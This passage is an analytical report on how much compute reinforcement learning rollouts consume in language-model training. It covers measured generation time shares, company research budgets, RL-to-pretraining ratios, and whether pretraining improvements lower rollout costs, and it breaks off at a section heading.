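The number of experiments a research group can run also depends on its compute budget. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the cost of a frontier experiment grew threefold a year, Anthropic could still run more of them each year with a constant share of its compute spending. If the cost grew 18-fold a year, it could run far fewer, even if each experiment remained cheap compared with human work.

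### Questions of fact that divide the views

People on all sides accept that a fixed capability gets cheaper and that the newest models often use a great deal of inference. They could settle much of the remaining disagreement by answering these questions:

- How much of an experiment's compute goes to generating rollouts? Cheaper inference saves little if most of it goes to something else.
- Does better pretraining let a policy succeed with fewer tokens and attempts, or do researchers move on to harder tasks and use up the saving?
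- How much do faster engines save in actual training runs, with their large batches and very long rollouts?
- How far can asynchronous training reduce waiting before stale rollouts harm learning?
- How many rollouts does a policy need to learn a skill, and how quickly are better algorithms reducing that number?
- Does grading remain cheap on tasks that have no simple checker?
- As tasks get longer, does their inference cost rise faster than the human time they would take, and faster than prices fall?
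- How many rollouts does a reliable evaluation of an agent need?
- How often do results from small, cheap models hold for the largest ones?

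## How much compute goes to generating rollouts

Generating rollouts takes about a fifth of the arithmetic in a typical reinforcement learning run but usually more than half of the time. Faster inference can therefore save a lot of time in a single run. The savings across a whole AI company are much less clear, because few companies publish how they divide their compute.

### Counting the operations

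For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, so generating a token costs about 2N. Many systems then run the finished rollout through the training software to recompute each token's probability, which costs another 2N. As Gholipour and colleagues explain, the inference engine and the training software can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical, and the mismatch can distort the update. The update itself costs about 6N, with 2N for a forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. Generation's share of the operations is then

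2N / (2N + 2N + 6N) = 20%

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a similar count to compare reinforcement learning with ordinary training. It counts 2N FLOPs for each generated token, plus another 2N if a reference model also processes the token.

The 20% figure assumes that the policy trains exactly once on every token it generates. Other choices change it:

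- Without the recomputation, the share is 25%.
- With a reference model as well as the recomputation, it is 17%.
- If the policy trains on each rollout four times, it falls to 7%.
- If the system throws away 60% of the tokens it generates, it rises to 38%.

The count also ignores attention, the part of the model that uses information from earlier tokens. Attention takes more arithmetic as rollouts get longer, but it does so in both the forward and backward passes, so ignoring it affects total compute more than the share that goes to generating rollouts. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used.

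Suppose that generation takes 70% of a step and everything else takes 30%, on the same machines. The machines perform 2N operations per token in the first part and 8N in the second, so the ratio of their speeds is

(8N / 0.3) / (2N / 0.7) ≈ 9.3

They work about nine times less efficiently while generating. That factor would be 4 if generation took 50% of the time and 36 if it took 90%. These figures slightly understate the gap because the time for everything else includes grading and copying weights, which involve little or none of the counted arithmetic.

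Most of the gap comes from decode, which has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system for agents, measured the two phases of inference while a Qwen3 model from Alibaba worked on software bugs. During one stretch of the run, prefill processed 96.7% of the tokens in 26.5% of the time, while decode took the other 73.5% of the time to produce the remaining 3.3%. A decoded token therefore took about 80 times as long as a prefilled one, although both need roughly the same arithmetic.

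### Measured shares of time

The same paper reports the highest rollout share among the original measurements of a training step. Gholipour and colleagues measured the lowest, using traces of requests to a production system. *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues), from Nvidia, profiles an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and reports a share between those two. Researchers may also come across figures from two other papers on faster training systems, *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

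| Source | Model or workload | Outputs | Set-up | Generation's share of time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production traces | Fairly short | Synchronous, first 60 steps | 49% | Own measurement |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Variant with long reasoning | Longer | Synchronous, first 60 steps | 58% | Own measurement |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and its base model | Long reasoning | Synchronous | 65–72% | Own measurement |
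| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench | Many turns with tools | 32 GPUs generating, 8 training | 81.8% | Own measurement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unspecified | Up to 16,000 tokens | Synchronous | Up to 70% | Unclear |
| Hu and colleagues | Various | Various | Various | 50–80% | Three other papers |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Various | Long in the highest case | Synchronous | About 70%, 85% and over 90% | Four other papers |

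The first four rows are the best evidence, along with the figure of up to 73% that Wu and colleagues measured for RLBoost on shared GPUs. The last two rows repeat other researchers' results, so treating them as separate evidence risks counting the same experiment twice. It is less clear which setup the 70% from Zhang and colleagues describes. They give it for rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, but their plotted breakdown is for an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

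Output length explains much of the spread. When Gholipour and colleagues switched to longer reasoning, generation's share rose from 49% to 58%, and they attribute their relatively low figures to the short responses in the original traces. Length matters so much because a synchronous step has to wait for the longest rollout. If decoding a token takes a roughly constant time τ, then

T_decode ≈ τ × (length of the longest rollout)

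The time for the update depends instead on the total number of tokens. If 500 rollouts in a batch of 512 have 2,000 tokens and the other 12 have 20,000, the update processes 21% more tokens than if all 512 had 2,000, but decoding takes up to ten times as long. The real increase is somewhat smaller because decoding speeds up as the other rollouts finish. Such batches are common. Hu and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile output was more than ten times as long as the median, both in a public set of mathematics problems and in production at the Chinese company Meituan.

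Some of the time recorded as generation is therefore idle time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a standard synchronous system lost 74% of its rollout capacity this way. Asynchronous training can recover some of that capacity.

Iso and colleagues expect generation to take a larger share in models bigger than their 8-billion-parameter one, but their evidence for large models comes from simulations.

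The 81.8% in *PEARL* is hard to compare with the others because it also depends on the number of GPUs assigned to each job. Generating a batch on 32 GPUs took 4.5 times as long as training on it with 8, so generation took 81.8% of the combined time (4.5 / 5.5). With only 16 GPUs generating, it took 5.7 times as long as training, for a share of 85%. Doubling the generating GPUs cut rollout time by only 19%, because each GPU had fewer rollouts to decode but still had to read the same weights.

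Multiplying each time by the number of GPUs gives a better idea of the compute used. Generation used 32 × 4.5 = 144 units of GPU time for every 8 that training used, or about 95% of the total, leaving out the time when training GPUs were idle. Zhu and colleagues also estimated that with unlimited GPUs for generation, and each worker handling one rollout at a time, rollouts would still take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for training.

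These profiles cover only training steps, not the evaluation between them. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, evaluation added about one rollout for every five in training. If evaluation rollouts took as long on average as training ones, they would raise generation's share of the whole experiment from 70% to about 74%. An experiment that only evaluates existing models has no updates, so nearly all its model compute goes to inference.

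### What a given share implies

Generation's share determines how much a faster engine can speed up a synchronous step. Let s be the share, g the factor by which generation gets faster, and u the factor for everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s/g + (1 − s)/u)

| Generation's share | Everything else twice as fast | Generation twice as fast | Generation instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.34 times | 1.32 times | 1.96 times |
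| 70% | 1.18 times | 1.54 times | 3.3 times |
| 85% | 1.08 times | 1.74 times | 6.7 times |

At the low end of the measurements, generation takes about half of each step, so speeding it up helps about as much as speeding up the rest. When generation takes 70% of the step, doubling its speed helps far more than doubling the speed of the rest, although even instant generation would still leave the step taking 30% as long as before. Doubling the speed of generation also reduces its share of the step from 70% to 54%, so a second doubling makes the step only 1.37 times faster.

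Iso and colleagues at Nvidia used a faster decoding method to cut generation from 100.0 to 56.6 seconds per step in one experiment and from 133.6 to 87.0 in another. Generation had taken 65–72% of step time, so the formula predicts speed-ups of about 1.4 and 1.3 for the whole step, which match the reported values.

The formula can also be used to estimate generation's share of run time when researchers did not publish it. Hu and colleagues report that their system made rollouts up to 8.2 times faster and whole runs up to 2.12 times faster on public benchmarks. If both figures came from the same run, generation took about 60% of the time before the speedup. This estimate is rough because their system also overlaps generation with training, which the formula doesn't account for.

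### Runs with separate GPUs for each job

In an asynchronous run, the slower of generation and training determines how long the run takes. If generation is slower, speeding up the training update doesn't shorten the run, though it may let the researchers use fewer training GPUs. For these runs, the split of GPU-hours between generation and training is more informative than the split of time.

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes four such runs with large open models. All four trained agents to fix software bugs, and in each the training GPUs waited for rollouts. The last column below adds this waiting time to the hours of the generating GPUs and gives the total as a share of all GPU hours. For the first run, it is (192 + 0.30 × 64) / 256, or about 83%.

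| Model and maximum length | GPUs generating | GPUs training | Time training GPUs waited | GPU-hours spent generating or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, 32,000 tokens | 192 | 64 | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, 32,000 tokens | 64 | 32 | 60% | 87% |
| GLM-5, 64,000 tokens | 128 | 128 | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 128,000 tokens | 24 | 32–48 | 30–60% | 53–77% |

The researchers chose how many GPUs to give each job, so the last column partly reflects their choices. For example, the low figures in the bottom row come from a run that used more GPUs for training than for generating rollouts. The training GPUs in that run still spent much of their time waiting, so a better balance would probably have required more GPUs for generation. One straggler in that run took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours.

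The first run provides another check on the ninefold gap in efficiency. Its 192 generating GPUs produced 1.95 rollouts per second, while its 64 training GPUs could process 2.75. Each training GPU could therefore process rollouts about 4.2 times as fast as a generating GPU could produce them. Because the training update takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, a training GPU did roughly 13 times as much useful arithmetic per second.

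Besides slow decoding, much of the compute for generation in these runs went to rollouts that never affected the weights. To avoid waiting for stragglers, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them, including some that had failed. In the GLM-5 run, the tasks were too easy. On average, all 16 rollouts succeeded on 55% of the problems, so those groups contributed nothing to learning, and the system filtered out many rollouts. A faster engine would only reduce the compute needed to generate these unused rollouts.

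### Research compute at whole companies

A company's research budget also covers pretraining, small trial runs, failed ideas and generating synthetic training data. In a study for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of this budget goes to the runs that produce released models.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
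|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their compute spending when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu matched the spending to models released about a quarter later and converted each model's training FLOP into dollars:

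cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves, is uncertain. So is the price, which they assumed to be between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models. Without the cost of training them, the share would be about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on video.

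The estimate for OpenAI is less direct. Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. It assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion running models for customers, about a quarter of the $6.8 billion total.

More recent figures from Anthropic look similar. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third to serve customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You for Epoch AI, reports that this spending is growing quickly, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

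None of these figures separates rollouts from other research. Final training runs include both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the other 77–90% of research compute includes experiments of every kind. If reinforcement learning experiments took 10% of the compute that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs, and used 70% of that compute on generation, their rollouts would have used about 6% of the company's research compute. If the experiments took 60%, the share would be about 38%, and the public accounts don't rule out either possibility.

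Spending is also an imperfect measure of the arithmetic performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is indirect evidence of whether inference is taking a larger share of training compute. A few developers have disclosed this ratio, and analysts have estimated it for others. Some figures cover all post-training, which also includes training on written examples.

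| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models before September 2024 | About 1% (post-training) | Epoch AI estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.6% (GPU-hours) | DeepSeek's figures |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Probably under 5% (post-training) | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 100% | xAI chart |
| Qwen models, around January 2026 | About 5% (post-training) | SemiAnalysis estimate |
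| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% (post-training) | Second-hand report |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | About 570%, including further pretraining | Second-hand report of Cursor's chart |

The 1% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It argues that OpenAI began rapidly expanding post-training in late 2024, after finding methods that made extra compute unusually valuable there. The size of the increase is unknown. In its account of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for the early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models.

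Kourabi and Patel (2026) give the estimates for Gemini and Qwen in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They believe that Google increased post-training for Gemini 3, but that it remained small compared with that of other leading developers.

The highest ratios are for Composer, a series of coding models from the software company Cursor. The web agency Digital Applied reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model, after Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5 went to Cursor's own training. If the other 15% went to training the base model, Cursor's training used 5.7 times as much compute.

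But that part was not all reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company also continued pretraining the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor is also an unusual case, because Moonshot had already done the original pretraining and Cursor could spend its own compute on later training. The ratio could be much lower for the larger model that Cursor is now training from scratch. Cursor's reinforcement learning certainly uses a lot of inference, since rollouts can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

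The ratios also depend on whether they compare operations or GPU-hours. R1-Zero's run took 3.6% as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's training, but only an estimated 0.4% as many operations. The run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, which probably averaged around 6,000 tokens given how their length grew during training, for a total of about 32 billion tokens. The model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so at 10 operations per parameter, the run took roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations.

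On these numbers, R1-Zero's GPUs ran at about 3% of their peak arithmetic speed. Denain and Wu give two ranges for this utilization in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and 3% falls only in the lower range. If other runs are similar, cost estimates for reinforcement learning that use the higher range are too low.

The same ambiguity affects the chart for Grok 4. If reinforcement learning and pretraining used equal GPU-hours, and generation took 70% of the reinforcement learning hours, generation took 35% of all training GPU-hours. If they used equal numbers of operations, reinforcement learning would have taken about 2.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, assuming pretraining is as efficient as the non-generation part of a reinforcement learning step. Generation would then account for about half of all training GPU-hours.

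Some experimental evidence suggests that reinforcement learning's share of compute will keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted scaling laws to small models and used them to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, it was better to do more pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. The smallest models had only 20 million parameters, so the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

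### Whether the share of inference is rising

Public data show that reinforcement learning grew from a very small part of training to a major part for some models, including Grok 4 and the Composer series. Generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, so inference almost certainly became a larger share of training for those models too. The data don't show this change at every company. For Qwen, a 5% ratio would put generation at only about 3% of training compute, even if all post-training was reinforcement learning and the ratio referred to GPU-hours.

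Public data do not show whether inference's share of total research compute is rising, because no published series tracks it. The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each cover a single period, and none separates inference from other research compute. A rise seems likely because developers now run more reinforcement learning experiments and evaluate agents on longer tasks.

Companies may start to publish more about how they allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If Anthropic repeated the snapshot with the same categories, readers could see a trend.

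*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development. Companies would log every job in GPU-hours, publish a summary as often as every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. But the proposal counts reinforcement learning rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own use of coding agents. The example summary has no separate figure for internal inference, so a company could follow the proposal in full without revealing how much compute it uses for rollouts.

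To settle how much compute goes to generating rollouts, companies would need to report accelerator-hours separately for training rollouts, evaluations, synthetic data, internal agents, pretraining and gradient updates. They would also need to count the hours chips spend waiting for rollouts, which can be a large part of a run. For individual models, it would help if developers published the GPU-hours for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for V3 and R1-Zero, and split the reinforcement learning hours into generating, waiting and updating.

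## Whether progress in pretraining makes rollouts cheaper

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, whose size, design and ability affect the cost of rollouts. Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, at least at OpenAI. Some pretraining advances make rollouts cheaper, but others only make pretraining cheaper. Developers can also spend the savings on a larger model, which makes each rollout more expensive.

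### Three factors in the cost

The cost of training a policy to a target level of skill is roughly a product:

cost ≈ R × L × c

Here R is the number of rollouts the policy needs to reach the target, L is the average number of tokens per rollout, and c is the cost per token. For R1-Zero, R was about 5.3 million and L was probably around 6,000. DeepSeek priced the run at $202,000, so c was about $6.30 per million tokens, including the gradient updates.

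Halving any one factor halves the cost if the others stay fixed, but the factors aren't independent. A larger base model may need fewer rollouts while costing more per token. Longer rollouts also raise the cost per token, because the engine has to read a longer KV cache.

### Which gains carry over

Better data and better optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) let a developer reach the same loss with less training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, starting from a design with 124 million parameters. A faster recipe saves pretraining compute, but a model of the same size and design costs just as much to run afterward, and at the same loss it will probably need about as many rollouts. If the developer keeps the training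 budget constant instead, the model reaches a lower loss, so R may fall while c stays the same.

Training a smaller model for longer reduces c directly. The usual reference point is the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of pretraining compute. Alibaba trained even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter. According to the review of earlier work in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Sardana and colleagues showed in 2024 that smaller models trained for longer can be the better choice when demand for inference is high. Reinforcement learning creates such demand. According to the same review, parameter count alone is an incomplete guide to efficiency because a model's design also affects its speed.

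A researcher who starts from an existing small model doesn't pay for the extra pretraining, because the model's developer already paid for it once. Every later experiment on that model costs less per token.

Mixture-of-experts layers also reduce c, though by less than they reduce arithmetic. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so it does about 18 times less arithmetic than a model that uses all its weights. However, decoding depends mainly on memory, and different rollouts in a batch need different experts, so the engine may still have to read most of the weights at every step. An ordinary model needs about 295 rollouts in a batch to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Because each expert processes only a small fraction of the batch, DeepSeek-V3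 would need about 5,300 by the same reasoning (295 × 671 / 37). It also has to keep all its experts in memory, and even at one byte per weight they would not fit on eight H100s.

Attention designs that shrink the KV cache matter most for long rollouts. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes open-weight models whose layers each have 64 query heads, which look up information from earlier tokens, but only 8 key-value heads, which store it. Eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each had its own. With 64 numbers per key or value and two bytes per number, one layer stores 2 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 2,048 bytes per token instead of 16,384. For a layer that covers the full context of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 268 MB per rollout instead of 2.1 GB. The same memory can hold eight times as many rollouts, and the engine reads an eighth as much cache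 for each new token. Developers usually choose such a design before pretraining, although they can also add sparse attention later, during reinforcement learning.

Faster training kernels and better parallelism carry over to rollouts least. Kernels are the low-level programs that run a model's operations on a chip, and parallelism is how a developer divides the work among chips. Improving either usually helps chips process many known tokens at once, but a rollout generates its tokens one by one. Kernels twice as fast would have saved half of the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3. In R1-Zero's run, they would have sped up only the work done after generation. If generation took 70% of each step, the step would have run about 1.18 times as fast.

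| Pretraining gain | Rollouts needed (R) | Tokens per rollout (L) | Cost per token (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data or optimizer, used to reach the same loss sooner | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Better data or optimizer, used to reach a lower loss at the same size | Fewer | Possibly fewer | No change |
| Smaller model trained longer to the same loss | Little change | Little change | Lower |
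| Mixture-of-experts layers, for the same loss | Little change | Little change | Lower, depending on batch size |
| Smaller KV cache | Little change | Little change | Lower, mainly for long rollouts |
| Faster training kernels and parallelism | No change | No change | Lower only for the update |

The entries for R and L are the least certain, because two models with the same loss can still respond differently to reinforcement learning.

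### Stronger base models waste fewer rollouts

Under GRPO, the policy learns only from groups whose scores differ. If it solves a task with probability p, and its G attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 1%, all rollouts in a group of 8 fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so only 7.7% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. At 20%, the chance that all eight fail drops to 16.8%, and 83.2% of groups are mixed. Dividing 8 by the fraction of groups that are mixed gives the average number of rollouts needed for each mixed group.

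| Success rate | Groups with both outcomes | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 20% | 83.2% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8.1 |
| 95% | 33.7% | 24 |

A base model that starts at 20% instead of 1% therefore needs about 11 times fewer rollouts for each mixed group. The saving over a whole run is smaller, because the weaker policy's success rate also rises as it learns. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which reinforcement learning makes little progress at first when accuracy starts low, because rewards are rare, then speeds up as successes become more common. In the same model, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked solutions, improves the policy immediately, so it is another way to raise the starting success rate.

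The average success rate can also be misleading. A model that always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the others averages 20% but produces no mixed groups. The proportion of tasks that the model solves only some of the time is what matters, and developers can increase it either by improving the model or by filtering out uninformative tasks.

Generating more rollouts per task is an inefficient way to make up for a weak model. At a success rate of 1%, 47% of groups of 64 rollouts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. Producing one mixed group therefore takes 135 rollouts on average, compared with 104 for groups of 8, although the larger mixed groups contain more successes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared 5 and 64 rollouts per task on easy and hard sets of school mathematics problems. Both settings ended at similar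 accuracy, but groups of 5 needed much less compute, especially on the hard set.

### Experiments that vary the base model

The best evidence comes from experiments that apply the same reinforcement learning recipe to different base models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* did this with chess, which made it practical to train many models. The researchers pretrained models on human games, taught them a reasoning format with synthetic examples, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A rollout scored 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

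For each run, the researchers fitted a line to the share of puzzles the model solved on one attempt:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, a is the score at that amount, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher values of a, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, depending on C_ref. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between b and the logarithm of the token count.

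Rearranging the line shows what this could mean for cost:

C = C_ref × 10^((target − a) / b)

Suppose the target is 10 points above a model's score at C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The model then needs 10 times C_ref to reach the target. A stronger base model that scores 5 points higher at C_ref needs only 3.2 times C_ref, or 2.6 times if it also gains 12 points per tenfold increase instead of 10. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a modest difference in the base model can save most of the compute.

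The study measures compute (C) in FLOP, so it counts the extra arithmetic larger models do for each token. But it doesn't count the time lost to memory limits during decoding, and its scaling law doesn't show how much of the saving comes from fewer rollouts and how much from shorter ones. The straight lines also hold only over part of the learning curve. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were close to the maximum score, which made their slopes look smaller.

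The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics as in chess. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with lower loss reached higher scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

Bansal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their own 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from these early checkpoints failed to improve, depending on the random seed, but this problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens. A stronger base model can therefore help avoid failed runs as well as wasted rollouts.

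Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining to improve results on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. One added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original 50 billion. The other kept the data the same and increased the model to 4 billion parameters. The larger model was more accurate both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original model did. The model trained on the extra data gained much more.

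The data change also raised pretraining compute by only about 20% and left c unchanged, while the larger model took about four times the pretraining compute and four times the arithmetic per rollout token. But the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving, so their comparison shows how much a policy eventually gains, not how many rollouts it needs to reach a given score.

Both studies suggest that pretraining data affects how well reinforcement learning works more than model size does. In the chess study, larger models improved only slightly faster for the same amount of data. Bansal and colleagues also found that a base model's pass@k, its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. This fits the arithmetic of mixed groups, because when successes are rare, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts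 is almost the same as the chance of a mixed group.

There is less evidence on L. In a footnote to his article for Epoch AI, Denain writes that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be driving models' growing ability to solve problems in a single forward pass. That makes pretraining the likely source, so a better base model might write less in each rollout.

### Spending the gain on larger models and harder tasks

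A gain that makes pretraining cheaper can make rollouts more expensive. Pretraining takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens. Under the Chinchilla ratio, D grows in proportion to N, so compute grows with N². Suppose new kernels let the same chips do four times as much pretraining in the same time. A developer with the same budget can then train a model with twice as many parameters on twice as many tokens. Each rollout token now costs about twice as much, so R × L has to halve to keep the cost of reinforcement learning the same.

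Whether it falls that far depends on the task. If the larger model's success rate rises from 1% to 20%, the saving from fewer wasted rollouts could easily outweigh the higher cost per token. If it rises from 20% to 50%, the number of rollouts per mixed group falls only from 9.6 to 8.1. The total cost then rises unless the model also learns more from each group or the rollouts get shorter.

Developers also have good reason to move on to harder tasks, because a policy that succeeds 95% of the time learns nothing from two-thirds of its groups. Harder tasks bring success rates back to a middle range, but they often take longer rollouts. The better base model has made the old tasks cheaper to learn, but the next experiment may cost as much as the last one or more.

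Some developers plan for very long runs anyway. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the training system for its MAI-Thinking-1 model as optimized for steady gains over many thousands of steps, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training. A developer on such a curve can always spend money saved on rollouts on a further gain. The company also decided not to rely on distillation, which would have been one way to start reinforcement learning with a higher success rate. It describes distillation as a faster way to acquire abilities but considers the resulting models harder to steer.

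A research group comparing two training algorithms on a fixed set of tasks can keep the saving from a better base model, but a group studying the newest and largest model on the hardest tasks it can attempt probably can't.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own record of pretraining progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should use perplexity as a shared measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the version that OpenAI plotted, log-perplexity. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to that token, and average the negative natural logarithms:

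log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

OpenAI measured log-perplexity for 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on how the analysts fit the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

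If the pattern from the chess study holds for much larger models, a drop in loss should reduce the number of rollouts needed to reach a given score. The effect might be strongest for coding agents, because OpenAI measured loss on code. But the total cost also depends on c, which depends on how OpenAI lowered the loss.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. The fix would have let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity that had built up. To the extent that the lower loss came from larger models, rather than from better data or methods at the same size, each token now costs more, which offsets at least some of the saving in rollouts.

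Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate efficiency from scale. For rollouts, the number of parameters each model uses per token would be a more useful axis. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can use the same pretraining FLOP, but their rollouts cost very different amounts.

There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz disagrees but notes that the sample of code was small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came too early to cause the 2026 break but could have exaggerated it, because longer tokens are harder to predict and would have hidden some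 of the earlier progress. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The acceleration in loss does not appear in two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Models that use them better can score higher on benchmarks even when the base model barely improves.

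If they are right, the lack of a break in the capability indexes doesn't rule out cheaper rollouts. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so a stronger base model might reach the same score with fewer tokens, which would reduce L without changing the index.

The loss data could even lead to more spending on rollouts. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, as Kaplan (2026) explains in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so such limits would give companies a reason to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning. Lorica credits Anthropic with raising this problem.

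### An experiment that would decide it

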